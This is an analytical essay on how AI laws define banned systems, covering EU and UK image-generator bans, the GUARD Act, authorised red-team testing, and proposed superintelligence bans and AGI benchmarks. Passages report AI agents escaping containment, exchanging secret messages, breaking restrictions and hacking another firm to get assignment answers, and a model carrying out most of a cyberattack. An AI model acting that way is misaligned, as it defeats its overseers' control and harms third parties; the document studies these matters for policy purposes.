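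Defining prohibited systems as those "capable of producing" certain content makes capability the test, and would cover most powerful image models. The EU's drafters rejected that result, explaining in Recital 12 of the amending regulation that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images.

Ease of modification matters most for open weights, and the EU text doesn't define a "significant" modification. A company that publishes weights probably couldn't rely on safeguards that an ordinary user could remove from a downloaded copy in a few minutes, but it probably could if removing them took an expert several weeks. Under the recital, which corrections are reasonable after misuse comes to light depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether the release was open-source. This is sensible, because a company can't recall copies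 that other people have downloaded. Bare weights are also arguably a model and not yet an "AI system", in which case the ban would apply to whoever added the interface.

### What an investigator can see

Content definitions are the easiest output definitions to apply because people can usually recognise the prohibited content. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online can take it to the police without knowing which program made it or how it was trained. Courts also often have experience with the category. The UK's CSA offence takes its definition of the images from statutes of 1978 and 2009, which judges and juries have applied for years. Content definitions also still apply when the technique changes. A digital forgery under the TAKE IT DOWN Act can come from AI or from "any other computer-generated or technological means".

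A single published picture can support a conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show how often or how well a system makes such pictures.

A single picture proves less about a tool. The picture rarely shows which system made it, so an investigator has to trace it or get the same result from the suspected tool. The EU's wording requires the outcome to be "reproducible", so one accidental picture isn't enough. Under the wording "made or adapted for", even a hundred pictures are only evidence of purpose, and a court would also look at how the maker built and sold the tool. The Shanghai court in the AlienChat case similarly considered the app's regular output together with its developers' settings.

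Some facts that matter in law aren't visible in the picture. Two identical nudes may differ in law because one person consented and the other didn't. Under the recital to the EU's ban, tools intended for intimate pictures should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. The UK leaves consent out of its definition of a nudification tool, so someone who builds an app for adults who want such pictures of themselves has made a "generator" and has to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use on people who had not agreed. This puts the burden of proof on the person who knows the safeguards best, but it means that even an honest developer has to prove a defence.

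For pictures of adults, the TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires that the picture not be a matter of public concern and that its publication cause harm or be intended to cause it. A definition based on content works best for child sexual abuse images, because the law recognises no consent and a court has less to establish beyond the image itself.

### Proving that it never happens

Testers can prove that a system produces forbidden pictures by finding one, but they can't prove that it never will. A general image model accepts almost any request, and testers can try only a small part of the requests that users will make. If the EU had required providers to prove that their systems never produce such pictures, no provider of a general image model could have complied.

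The EU requires safeguards instead, but its text sets two standards for them. Article 5 calls for measures that "reliably prevent" the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and that correct misuse when someone observes or reports it. Recital 12 treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing the material. A model that fails once in a million attempts might meet the recital's standard but fail a strict reading of the article. A recital can't override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words. The ban applies only from 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so it is too new for regulators to have settled the question.

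To check safeguards, the regulator must also examine the system itself. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Article 5 lists "architecture" among the features that may make the material a foreseeable outcome. The definition remains hard to evade, because a provider can't avoid it by changing the architecture. But a user's screenshot is no longer enough to decide the case, and a small provider may struggle to know what the state of the art requires.

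The UK's child sexual abuse (CSA) offence has no defence based on safeguards, because no version of a tool made for CSA is acceptable, however well its safeguards work.

### "Indistinguishable" and "human-like"

Some content definitions depend on how an output looks to a viewer. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a fake is a digital forgery only if a reasonable person who views it as a whole couldn't tell it from a real picture. The fakes that meet this standard will change as the technology improves and viewers learn to spot flaws. Publishers may also be able to avoid the Act by leaving in an obvious defect, or printing "AI-generated" across the picture, and arguing that nobody would take it for a photograph. A court might not accept the argument about the label, but the Act doesn't rule it out. Neither the defect nor the label would make the picture much less humiliating for the person shown.

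The EU's word, "realistic", leaves less room for this. According to the recital, the person's face, voice or body must be credible, but the setting need not be, and the depiction need not fully match the person's real appearance. The ban would cover a convincing nude of a politician standing on the Moon, even though no reasonable person would mistake it for a real photograph. Cartoonish and physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban.

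Appearance is harder to judge in conversation. The GUARD Act, as senators introduced it in October 2025, defined an AI companion as a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy. Because nearly every modern chatbot gives human-like responses, the definition depended on what the chatbot was designed to do, and a company could say it had designed its product for homework.

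The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a rewritten bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The new text, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, drops both phrases. A companion must now simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and do so in one of two ways:

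- It persistently shows affection or attachment to the user, or engages in exchanges in which the user makes emotional disclosures.
- It keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

This is a better definition for a ban. An investigator can look for the behaviour in chat records, and a company that wants to avoid the ban has to make its chatbot less affectionate or remove its character, which is roughly what the sponsors want. But a single reply proves little, because "persistent" and "sustained" describe a pattern over time. The clause on emotional disclosures also depends partly on the user. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a homework assistant about panicking before exams, and it responds kindly every evening for a week. The bill gives no way of telling when the assistant becomes a companion. The company would have to decide in advance,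 because it must verify a user's age when the user creates an account. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates have called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The committee also reworded the bill's criminal provisions. The original would have punished a developer who knew, or recklessly ignored, that a chatbot "poses a risk of" drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. Any general chatbot might pose some risk of that. The new version applies to a chatbot that "engages minors in" such conduct or describes it to them erotically, which a transcript can show. The maximum fine rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence.

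### When the test is itself a crime

Testing whether a system can make child sexual abuse images may produce one, which is a serious crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from testing models for such material, or faced significant legal risk if they did. Without these tests, developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked, which would make a law requiring reliable safeguards hard to obey. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such images from the internet, made the same complaint about testing in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025).

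Nudification is easier to test lawfully, because a tester can ask adult volunteers for consent or use pictures of people who don't exist, whereas no consent can make a CSA image lawful. Even so, the British government decided to extend its original clause, which dealt only with CSA image-generators. Hanson (2025) announced in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another peer, that the clause would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and other child abuse material such as advice on grooming.

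The resulting scheme is in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It would work as follows:

1. The government makes regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers, and may set conditions and charge fees.
3. An authorised tester has a defence to listed offences when checking whether a technology was made for creating prohibited material or could be used to create it.
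4. If a tester breaks the conditions, the government can withdraw the authorisation, and the regulations may make the breach a crime punishable by a fine.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that they could examine a model before its release, so a definition based on content can be applied before anyone is harmed. But testing is voluntary, and the power only offers a defence to people who do it. The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but the government doesn't appear to have made the regulations yet, and nobody has the defence without them.

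The list of offences also omits the new offence of making or supplying a nudification tool, although it includes the CSA image-generator offence and the offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult. An evaluator who altered a model to test its safeguards might therefore need to rely on a different defence, such as the one for preventing crime. Ministers can add the nudification tool offence to the list by regulation.

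The EU has left the matter to its member states. Its ban on CSA tools makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning the person had a lawful reason for the act. Under Recital 13, this includes evaluation and red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave) to check compliance with the ban. But a recital can't create a defence that a country's criminal law lacks, so the same test might be lawful in one member state and a crime in another.

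Requiring authorisation to run a test also limits who can check the results. Independent researchers can't repeat the test without it, and a developer who disputes a finding will need either authorisation or an authorised tester willing to run the test again.

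## Definitions by capability: the bills to ban superintelligence

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have defined the banned system by its abilities. A content definition relies on evidence such as a picture or transcript, but these legislators can't wait for such evidence because they fear an irreversible disaster.

Four texts, none of them law, define AI systems by their capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the United Kingdom. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the US government test advanced models, and it also defines superintelligence. The fourth text, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,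 would limit training compute.

The bills use three kinds of definition. A *human comparison* measures the system against people. A *catastrophe test* covers systems that could cause a particular disaster. A *precursor list* names lesser abilities that the drafters expect to appear on the way to superintelligence.

| Text | What makes a system superintelligent | Precursors | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
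| Sanders–Casar bill | It exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Include help with designing weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions | Permanent ban; up to 20 years in prison |
| Sobel's bill | It can seriously damage UK security by overcoming the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Hacking, manipulation, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology; also automated AI research | Permanent ban; up to life in prison |
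| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | It combines long-term autonomous operation with superhuman cognitive performance | A list of "adverse incidents" instead | Federal testing |
| MIRI's draft agreement | It could destroy humanity | Compute limits instead | International ban |

### "Match or exceed" becomes "exceeds"

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 but had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published that day, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people's cognitive performance in a broad range of "domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The accompanying press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, set a higher bar by describing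 systems that "surpass human intelligence".

In reports of the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September, a system must exceed human performance, not just match it, to count as superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), both use "exceeds". The sponsors seem to have dropped "match" from the definition between the announcement and the bill.

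They had good reason to, because a model that does many kinds of desk work about as well as an ordinary adult arguably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a ban on such models could have applied to products already on sale. "Most" is also stricter than "a broad range", but nobody can determine what counts as most domains without a list of all of them. The phrase "domains or tasks" also lets a prosecutor choose which to count. A mathematics program might exceed people in most mathematical tasks while working within a single domain.

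Without the summary's phrase "can easily be modified", a company could avoid the ban by selling a model that falls just short of human performance, knowing that customers would take it past that level by adding tools or a little more training. For images, the same wording mainly affects safeguards that users can remove. For superintelligence, it would also cover abilities that nobody has yet drawn out of a model, so a court would have to judge a modified version that doesn't exist.

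The bill would also ban systems that meet a catastrophe test. The sponsors' summary applied this test to systems that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is much easier than disempowering humanity, and a well-run disinformation campaign might manage it. The reports of 23 September describe the test as the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

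Accounts differ on whether regulators would ban systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics" or treat those characteristics as warning signs. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on such systems, and the characteristics would include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters a great deal because regulators can watch for deception in every model on the market, but banning every model capable of it would leave few chatbots, since a program that can write a detective story can also write a convincing lie.

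The bill also defines systems by an input, training compute. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

### The power to overcome a government

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted Sobel's bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The text published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as an AI system whose capabilities let it "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, and therefore do "serious damage" to the country's security. The definition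 does not compare the system with humans.

The bill defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour, in response to inputs or changes around it, "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". Like the word "infers" in the EU's definition, this doesn't specify a technique, so a developer can't avoid it by changing the architecture. It probably covers anything that learns from data, including spam filters. This breadth isn't a problem in the definition of superintelligence, which also requires capabilities that spam filters lack, such as the ability to overcome the police.

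The definition's verbs are also broad. Criminals use encrypted phones to circumvent the police every day, and an adaptive version of such a tool falls outside the definition only because the definition requires serious damage to national security.

The definition doesn't require the system to act by itself. Foreign intelligence officers could use an AI hacking system to shut down British police networks, choosing each target and approving each step. The system would still appear to meet the definition because its capabilities allow it to cause serious damage, although most people would call it a cyberweapon. The ban also binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence might commit an offence by building an adaptive system capable of defeating a foreign army, since the same system could presumably defeat the British one.

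Sobel and ControlAI have used a narrower definition in a proposed amendment to another bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defines superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security", evade human oversight and upset international stability. The word "autonomously" would exclude the cyberweapon, and the "and" means that a system must be capable of all three. Covering too many systems does less harm in a temporary shutdown order than in a ban with a life sentence, so it is odd that the ban has the broader definition.

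### Banning the steps before superintelligence

In practice, Sobel's bill would work mainly through its rules on three types of precursor. "Precursor resources" are inputs. The government would have to list computing power as one, and could make suppliers keep registers of their customers. "Precursor accelerants" are research goals, starting with automated AI research. "Precursor skills" are abilities of an AI system, and the government would have to specify at least four.

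| Precursor skill | The system can, without meaningful human direction, | A lawful system that may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity attack | gain unauthorised access to computer systems | a tool that looks for weaknesses in a client's network |
| Human manipulation | persuade or deceive people into actions likely to cause serious harm | a persuasive companion chatbot |
| Financial resource acquisition | obtain or control enough money or credit to buy infrastructure, services or staff | an investment fund's automated trader |
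| High-risk technology development | design, make, modify or procure technology that poses a substantial risk to the public, such as weapons or vehicles that can cause physical harm | software that designs drones |

The bill makes it a crime to intentionally do work "designed to produce a material improvement" in one of these skills, though having one wouldn't make a system illegal. Such work counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence, which carries up to life in prison. Companies face fines of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Intending the work to produce benefits of any kind is no defence.

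A ban on material improvements means legislators don't have to decide how much hacking ability is too much, and models already in use could stay in use. But an improvement has to be measured against something. Under the bill, an improvement is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would see a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity" for the skill, apparently compared with the same system earlier. A model has no skills before it is trained, so under a literal reading, a developer who trained a mediocre hacking tool from scratch would have produced a large improvement, even if better tools were already on sale. The bill doesn't compare each new model with the best existing one, which would avoid this result.

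A second condition narrows the definition by counting an ability as a precursor skill only if getting better at it is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to a superintelligent system. A fund could argue that a better trading program is no closer to overcoming the government. A seller of security tools would have a harder time arguing this, because a tool that breaks into a client's network with permission could also break into others without it.

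Abilities also tend to improve together. A model that becomes better at programming will usually become better at hacking, whatever its developer wanted. The bill would therefore require the government to make rules on precursor skills, which are harmless in themselves but likely to carry over to dangerous ones. A developer who only wanted a model that was better at programming wouldn't have *designed* the improvement in hacking but could still be guilty of recklessness. Once a precursor skill has materially improved, the bill creates a presumption that the developer's work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. The court would then have to decide whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have gone ahead, taking into account any failure to heed warnings or test results.

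The offence of automated AI research is easier to avoid. It covers AI systems that materially influence the goals or methods of research when no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. A laboratory could let its agents plan everything and have an employee click "approve" at each stage. For precursor skills, the bill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it doesn't extend that rule to accelerants. This looks like an oversight, and a few words would fix it. Some cross-references also need fixing. In ControlAI's copy, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring safety precautions points to a subsection about reviewing an assessment.

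### A testing bill and a draft treaty

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing programme under the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. The programme's scope depends on compute. According to Congress Docket's summary, an "advanced artificial intelligence system" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless Congress approves a different definition from the Secretary of Energy. The bill text on Congress.wiki counts publishing an open-source system as deploying it, so releasing a model openly wouldn't exempt its developer from the programme.

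Its definition of superintelligence requires both superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation. A system that answered every question better than any expert but stopped after each answer would not meet this definition, though it would meet one based only on comparison with humans. The autonomy requirement seems wise, because most accounts of how AI could escape control involve a system that pursues a goal over weeks or months. But autonomy is easy to add, since a programmer can write a loop that feeds a model's answers back to it as new instructions.

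The bill separately defines "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" and attempts at any of these. These are events, so a tester can record them without deciding whether the system as a whole is superintelligent. Compute determines which models need testing, so a mistake about superintelligence would matter much less here than under a ban.

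MIRI's draft agreement has the highest threshold of the four, the ability to destroy humanity. Inspectors would seldom need to apply it, because the agreement relies mainly on compute limits and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they concede that better AI or new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective, and that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist.

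### What a court would need to see

To compare AI with humans, someone has to choose the people, the tasks and the pass mark. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko said that the best definition of superintelligence came from a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI into five levels (Parallel Parliament, 2026). AI at level 1 is about as capable as an unskilled person, and AI at level 5 outperforms every human. The Sanders–Casar phrase, as reporters give it, could refer to almost any point between them. A model may answer tax law questions better than the average adult but worse than any tax lawyer, so whether it "exceeds human cognitive performance" depends on which human the court uses for comparison.

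Once the choices are made, testers can gather evidence in a familiar way, by giving the same tasks to people and to the system and comparing the results. Turning those results into a score that a court could rely on is still a large job.

A catastrophe test cannot be settled by direct experiment. A prosecutor would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the system's results in hacking exercises, its record of deceiving testers and expert opinion on whether these abilities would together enable it to bring down a government. The defence would call its own experts, and neither side could point to an earlier case.

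Whether a system meets the definition also depends on things outside it. If software companies repair the flaws that a model can exploit, the model may no longer be able to disable police networks, even though it has not changed. It could regain that ability when somebody finds new flaws. The same model could therefore meet the definition at some times and not at others, depending on how well a government maintains its computers.

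What AI can do can also depend on how many copies are running. Sanders's office cites an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Axios reports that they also hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment. One agent working alone might not have managed this. If the "system" is a single copy of a model, it may fall outside a catastrophe test that a thousand copies would meet. The number of copies depends on how much computing power the owner buys, so the test depends partly on an input.

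Precursor abilities are easier to prove, since testers can examine them one at a time. To check for hacking ability, they can let the system attack an isolated copy of a company's network. Sobel's bill would also let government inspectors test a system while forbidding the developer to watch or to keep the results, which would make it harder for the developer to train its next model for the test.

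The word "independently" in that bill is difficult to apply. Baroness Foster told the Lords about a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in which Anthropic's model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tasks autonomously and people did the rest. Under the bill, the model has the skill only if their part did not amount to "meaningful human direction or control over the material steps". Their part might have been choosing the victim and deciding what to steal, which sounds like meaningful direction, or only pressing a key to continue. The Hugging Face case is clearer because, according to Axios, the agents had escaped containment.

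### Hard cases

Each kind of definition gives some odd results for particular systems. This table uses the human comparison reported from the Sanders–Casar bill. The precursors column shows only whether a system has a listed ability, because the legal consequence of having one differs between the bills.

| System | Human comparison | Catastrophe test | Precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves famous theorems, but does office research worse than an employee | Depends on how the court counts domains | Arguable under Sobel's bill; no under the draft agreement | Very likely has several |
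| Superhuman at predicting protein structures only | No | No | None, unless it helps to design biological weapons |
| Superhuman at hacking only | No | Possibly under Sobel's bill | Has one |
| Better than people at nearly everything, but always obeys | Yes | Yes, if its abilities are great enough | Has most or all |

The first row describes the frontier models of late 2026. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, yet they may still investigate a question and write it up less well than a good employee would. A prosecutor could list algebra, geometry, number theory, programming and chemistry as separate domains and show that the model beats people in most of them. A defence lawyer could count all of those as one domain, technical problem-solving, and divide office work into interviewing, budgeting, planning, negotiating and judging which findings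 matter. Neither list would be dishonest, so a legislature can prevent the argument only by writing the list itself or appointing someone to do so.

The weakness at office work is somewhat relevant to the catastrophe test, because overthrowing a government would take months of planning with incomplete information, and office research requires the same kind of judgement on a small scale. It isn't conclusive, because a system can break into computers without being good at writing reports.

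A definition based on comparison with humans works best for narrow systems. Lord Tarassenko pointed out that DeepMind's taxonomy separates narrow AI from general AI, and that by its measure narrow superintelligence already exists in AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. Hardly anyone wants to ban AlphaFold, and a definition that requires superiority in most domains doesn't cover it, unless a court relies on the words "or tasks". The same requirement exempts a system that can only break into computers, however dangerous it is. Sobel's test covers that system if it could do enough damage, which makes the test closer to what people fear, since their fear has little to do with how many subjects a system has mastered.

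None of the definitions in the two bans depends on what a system tends to do, so the bans would apply equally to perfectly obedient and rebellious systems. This does not fit well with the arguments for the bans. Sobel warned MPs of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", but his bill would also ban a system that people fully controlled. In the Lords, the Bishop of Hereford, who supports a moratorium, said there would be little to fear from mere intelligence at the service of the common good, and was worried instead about a machine that sets its own goals.

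There is still a decent case for ignoring tendencies. Ability is hard to remove from a model, but a developer, or a thief who steals the weights, can change its behaviour with a modest amount of further training. A model that behaves well during a test may not do so afterwards. If the law exempted obedient systems, every developer would claim to have one, and the regulator would have to disprove claims about how a system will behave in untested circumstances. But without that exemption, the law would also ban an obedient system that outdid people at nearly everything, which might be the most useful tool ever made.

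### Too early or too late

Critics can object that the human comparison may cover models that people already use, and that the catastrophe test may identify a prohibited system only after a catastrophe has happened.

Changing "match" to "exceeds" partly answers the first objection. In the replies that Roll Call reported, Casar addressed the bill's breadth only in general terms, saying that it would not pause all AI systems and that the technology might lead to medical breakthroughs. The bill may even be intended to cover some of today's strongest models. In the September press release, Casar called for an immediate ban on "AI systems too powerful to control", and every incident that Sanders's office listed involved existing models. That position is coherent, but it amounts to a ban on current frontier AI. Roll Call notes that people generally use "superintelligence" for a theoretical AI beyond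 both current models and human-level AI, so a voter who supports the bill because of its title may want a narrower ban than the bill would impose.

The precursor characteristics make this problem worse. If the bill bans every system that displays one, "exceeds" hardly matters, because a model that could deceive would be illegal long before it exceeded anyone at most things. "Uplift" also needs a measure of how much help, to whom, and compared with what, because even a chemistry textbook gives some help to a person who wants to make a chemical weapon.

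The second objection is more serious for a ban on creating superintelligence, because the first undeniable proof that a system can disempower humanity might be that it has done so. Both bans and the draft agreement address this by basing most of their enforcement on something other than proof of that capability. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause large training runs, and MIRI's draft agreement would limit compute. Sobel's bill would punish attempts and reckless risk-taking, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to show that anyone had finished building a superintelligence.

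Intention is easier to prove than capability when companies announce what they are trying to build. Several peers in the January debate observed that the major AI companies explicitly aim to build superintelligence. Such announcements would be useful evidence, though lawyers would probably advise companies to stop making them. They would not be conclusive, because a company could reply that by "superintelligence" it means an excellent scientific assistant under human control, and that it does not intend to build anything that could overcome the British state.

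Sobel's bill also provides for emergency directions. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop work or restrict a system, even if the developer had broken no rule, on a reasonable belief that a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security. A direction would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after a review and a statement to Parliament. The standard of proof is far lower than for the criminal ban, which requires a jury to be sure. The lower standard is right for a temporary order that may be needed before the evidence is complete. This is probably the most workable use of a capability definition in the four texts, because an official would judge one ability at a time and a mistaken direction would expire within six months unless renewed.

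### How politicians have received the bills

Neither ban is likely to pass soon. Pinsent Masons points out that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time. Fortune considers the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations in the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

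Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's Safety Systems team and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was speaking personally. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar said that others, some of them in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Most of this public argument has been about whether to have a ban at all, with much less attention to the wording of the definitions.

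The British government has been cautious about the concept. In a written answer of 17 December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd referred to "considerable debate and uncertainty" around both human-level AI and superintelligence, but accepted that the possibility must be taken seriously. In the January debate, she credited Lord Tarassenko with bringing precision to the definitions and didn't repeat that the terms were in dispute. She also said that nobody can be sure how AI will develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. The government prefers to leave most AI to existing regulators at the point of use and to have its AI Security Institute, which had by then tested more than 30 models, study the risks. Three days before the debate, Baroness Lloyd declined to speculate about future legislation when pressed on new laws,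 according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive is a weak reason not to define it. Lord Clement-Jones argued that regulating use sector by sector fails once a system is more intelligent than its regulator. Other peers doubted that any definition would help. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and wanted a consultation on general AI instead, with the possibility of compulsory safety tests. Lord Markham feared that North Korea or a terrorist group could build superintelligence undetected while Britain held back.

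Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, offered a precedent from embryo research. In the 1980s, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days. At the time, scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Baroness Harding had raised the same example earlier that week, as a case in which Britain settled the moral question before the technology arrived. It is a good precedent for acting early, but the Warnock limit was set in days, which any laboratory can count. The developer of an improving model has no comparable way to tell how close it is to a limit on capability, and can count only the operations used to train it.

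## Turning a capability definition into a test

Suppose a legislature banned any AI system that can "match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks", much as Sanders and Casar's first summary did. To apply those words to a particular model, a regulator would first have to choose which abilities count and sample tasks that require them. It would then find people to compare with the model and decide how much time and which tools each side gets. It would also have to score the results, set a pass mark, calculate the margin of error and decide who makes the final decision. Competent people could make any of these choices differently, and the result would often change.

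### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt at the first step. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the total score, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

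| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

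Both models are now old, but GPT-5's uneven profile is useful for testing legal wording. If the regulator says that a model matches people in an ability when it earns at least half the points, GPT-5 matches them in five of the ten abilities. That may be "a broad range", but it isn't "most", the word used in later reports of the bill. The regulator could also reasonably count storing and retrieving memories as a single ability, in which case GPT-5 would match people in five of nine abilities, which is "most".

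The half-marks rule was also arbitrary. GPT-5 would match people in three abilities if the regulator required 9 points out of 10, and in eight if it required 4.

An average also lets a high mathematics score offset a lack of long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that penalises uneven profiles, which lowers GPT-5's result from 57 percent to about 24 percent. Multiplying the ten scores together would give GPT-5 a zero.

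Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and none of their ten abilities is hacking or weapons design. Their score therefore measures how much of a person's mental range a model covers. That suits a ban on human-level generality, but it is another proxy if the ban is meant to prevent catastrophe. They also specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so that people can use the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition current, but two inspectors could give the same model different scores.

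Even with fixed tests, the choice of abilities can reverse a ranking. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the software engineering version, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A legal limit of 165 would ban only Astra if the law used the general index, and only Fable if it used the software engineering version.

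### What benchmarks measure

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and the same problem arises when testing a language model for "reasoning".

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well language model benchmarks deal with it. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, narrowed them down by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts go through the 445 benchmarks that remained. The experts found faults at every stage:

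- **Definitions:** 78 percent of the papers defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness".
- **Tasks:** fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.
- **Sampling:** 12 percent took their questions only from whatever data was easy to get, and another 27 percent did so in part.
- **Statistics:** only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

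Convenient test questions can be subtly misleading. Mathematics exams for students without calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model may do well on them and still fail when the numbers get larger.

The percentages are approximate, since pairs of experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately often. The benchmarks also date from 2018 to 2024, and researchers built them to compare models rather than to serve as evidence in a prosecution. But a defence lawyer could question a prosecution expert on each item in the same list, and an expert who relied on a typical benchmark could not give a margin of error.

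### A tie on the index

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) shows how much a capability measurement can depend on the sample of tasks. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own daily work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If a law defined its limit as an index score, a regulator would have to treat the two models alike.

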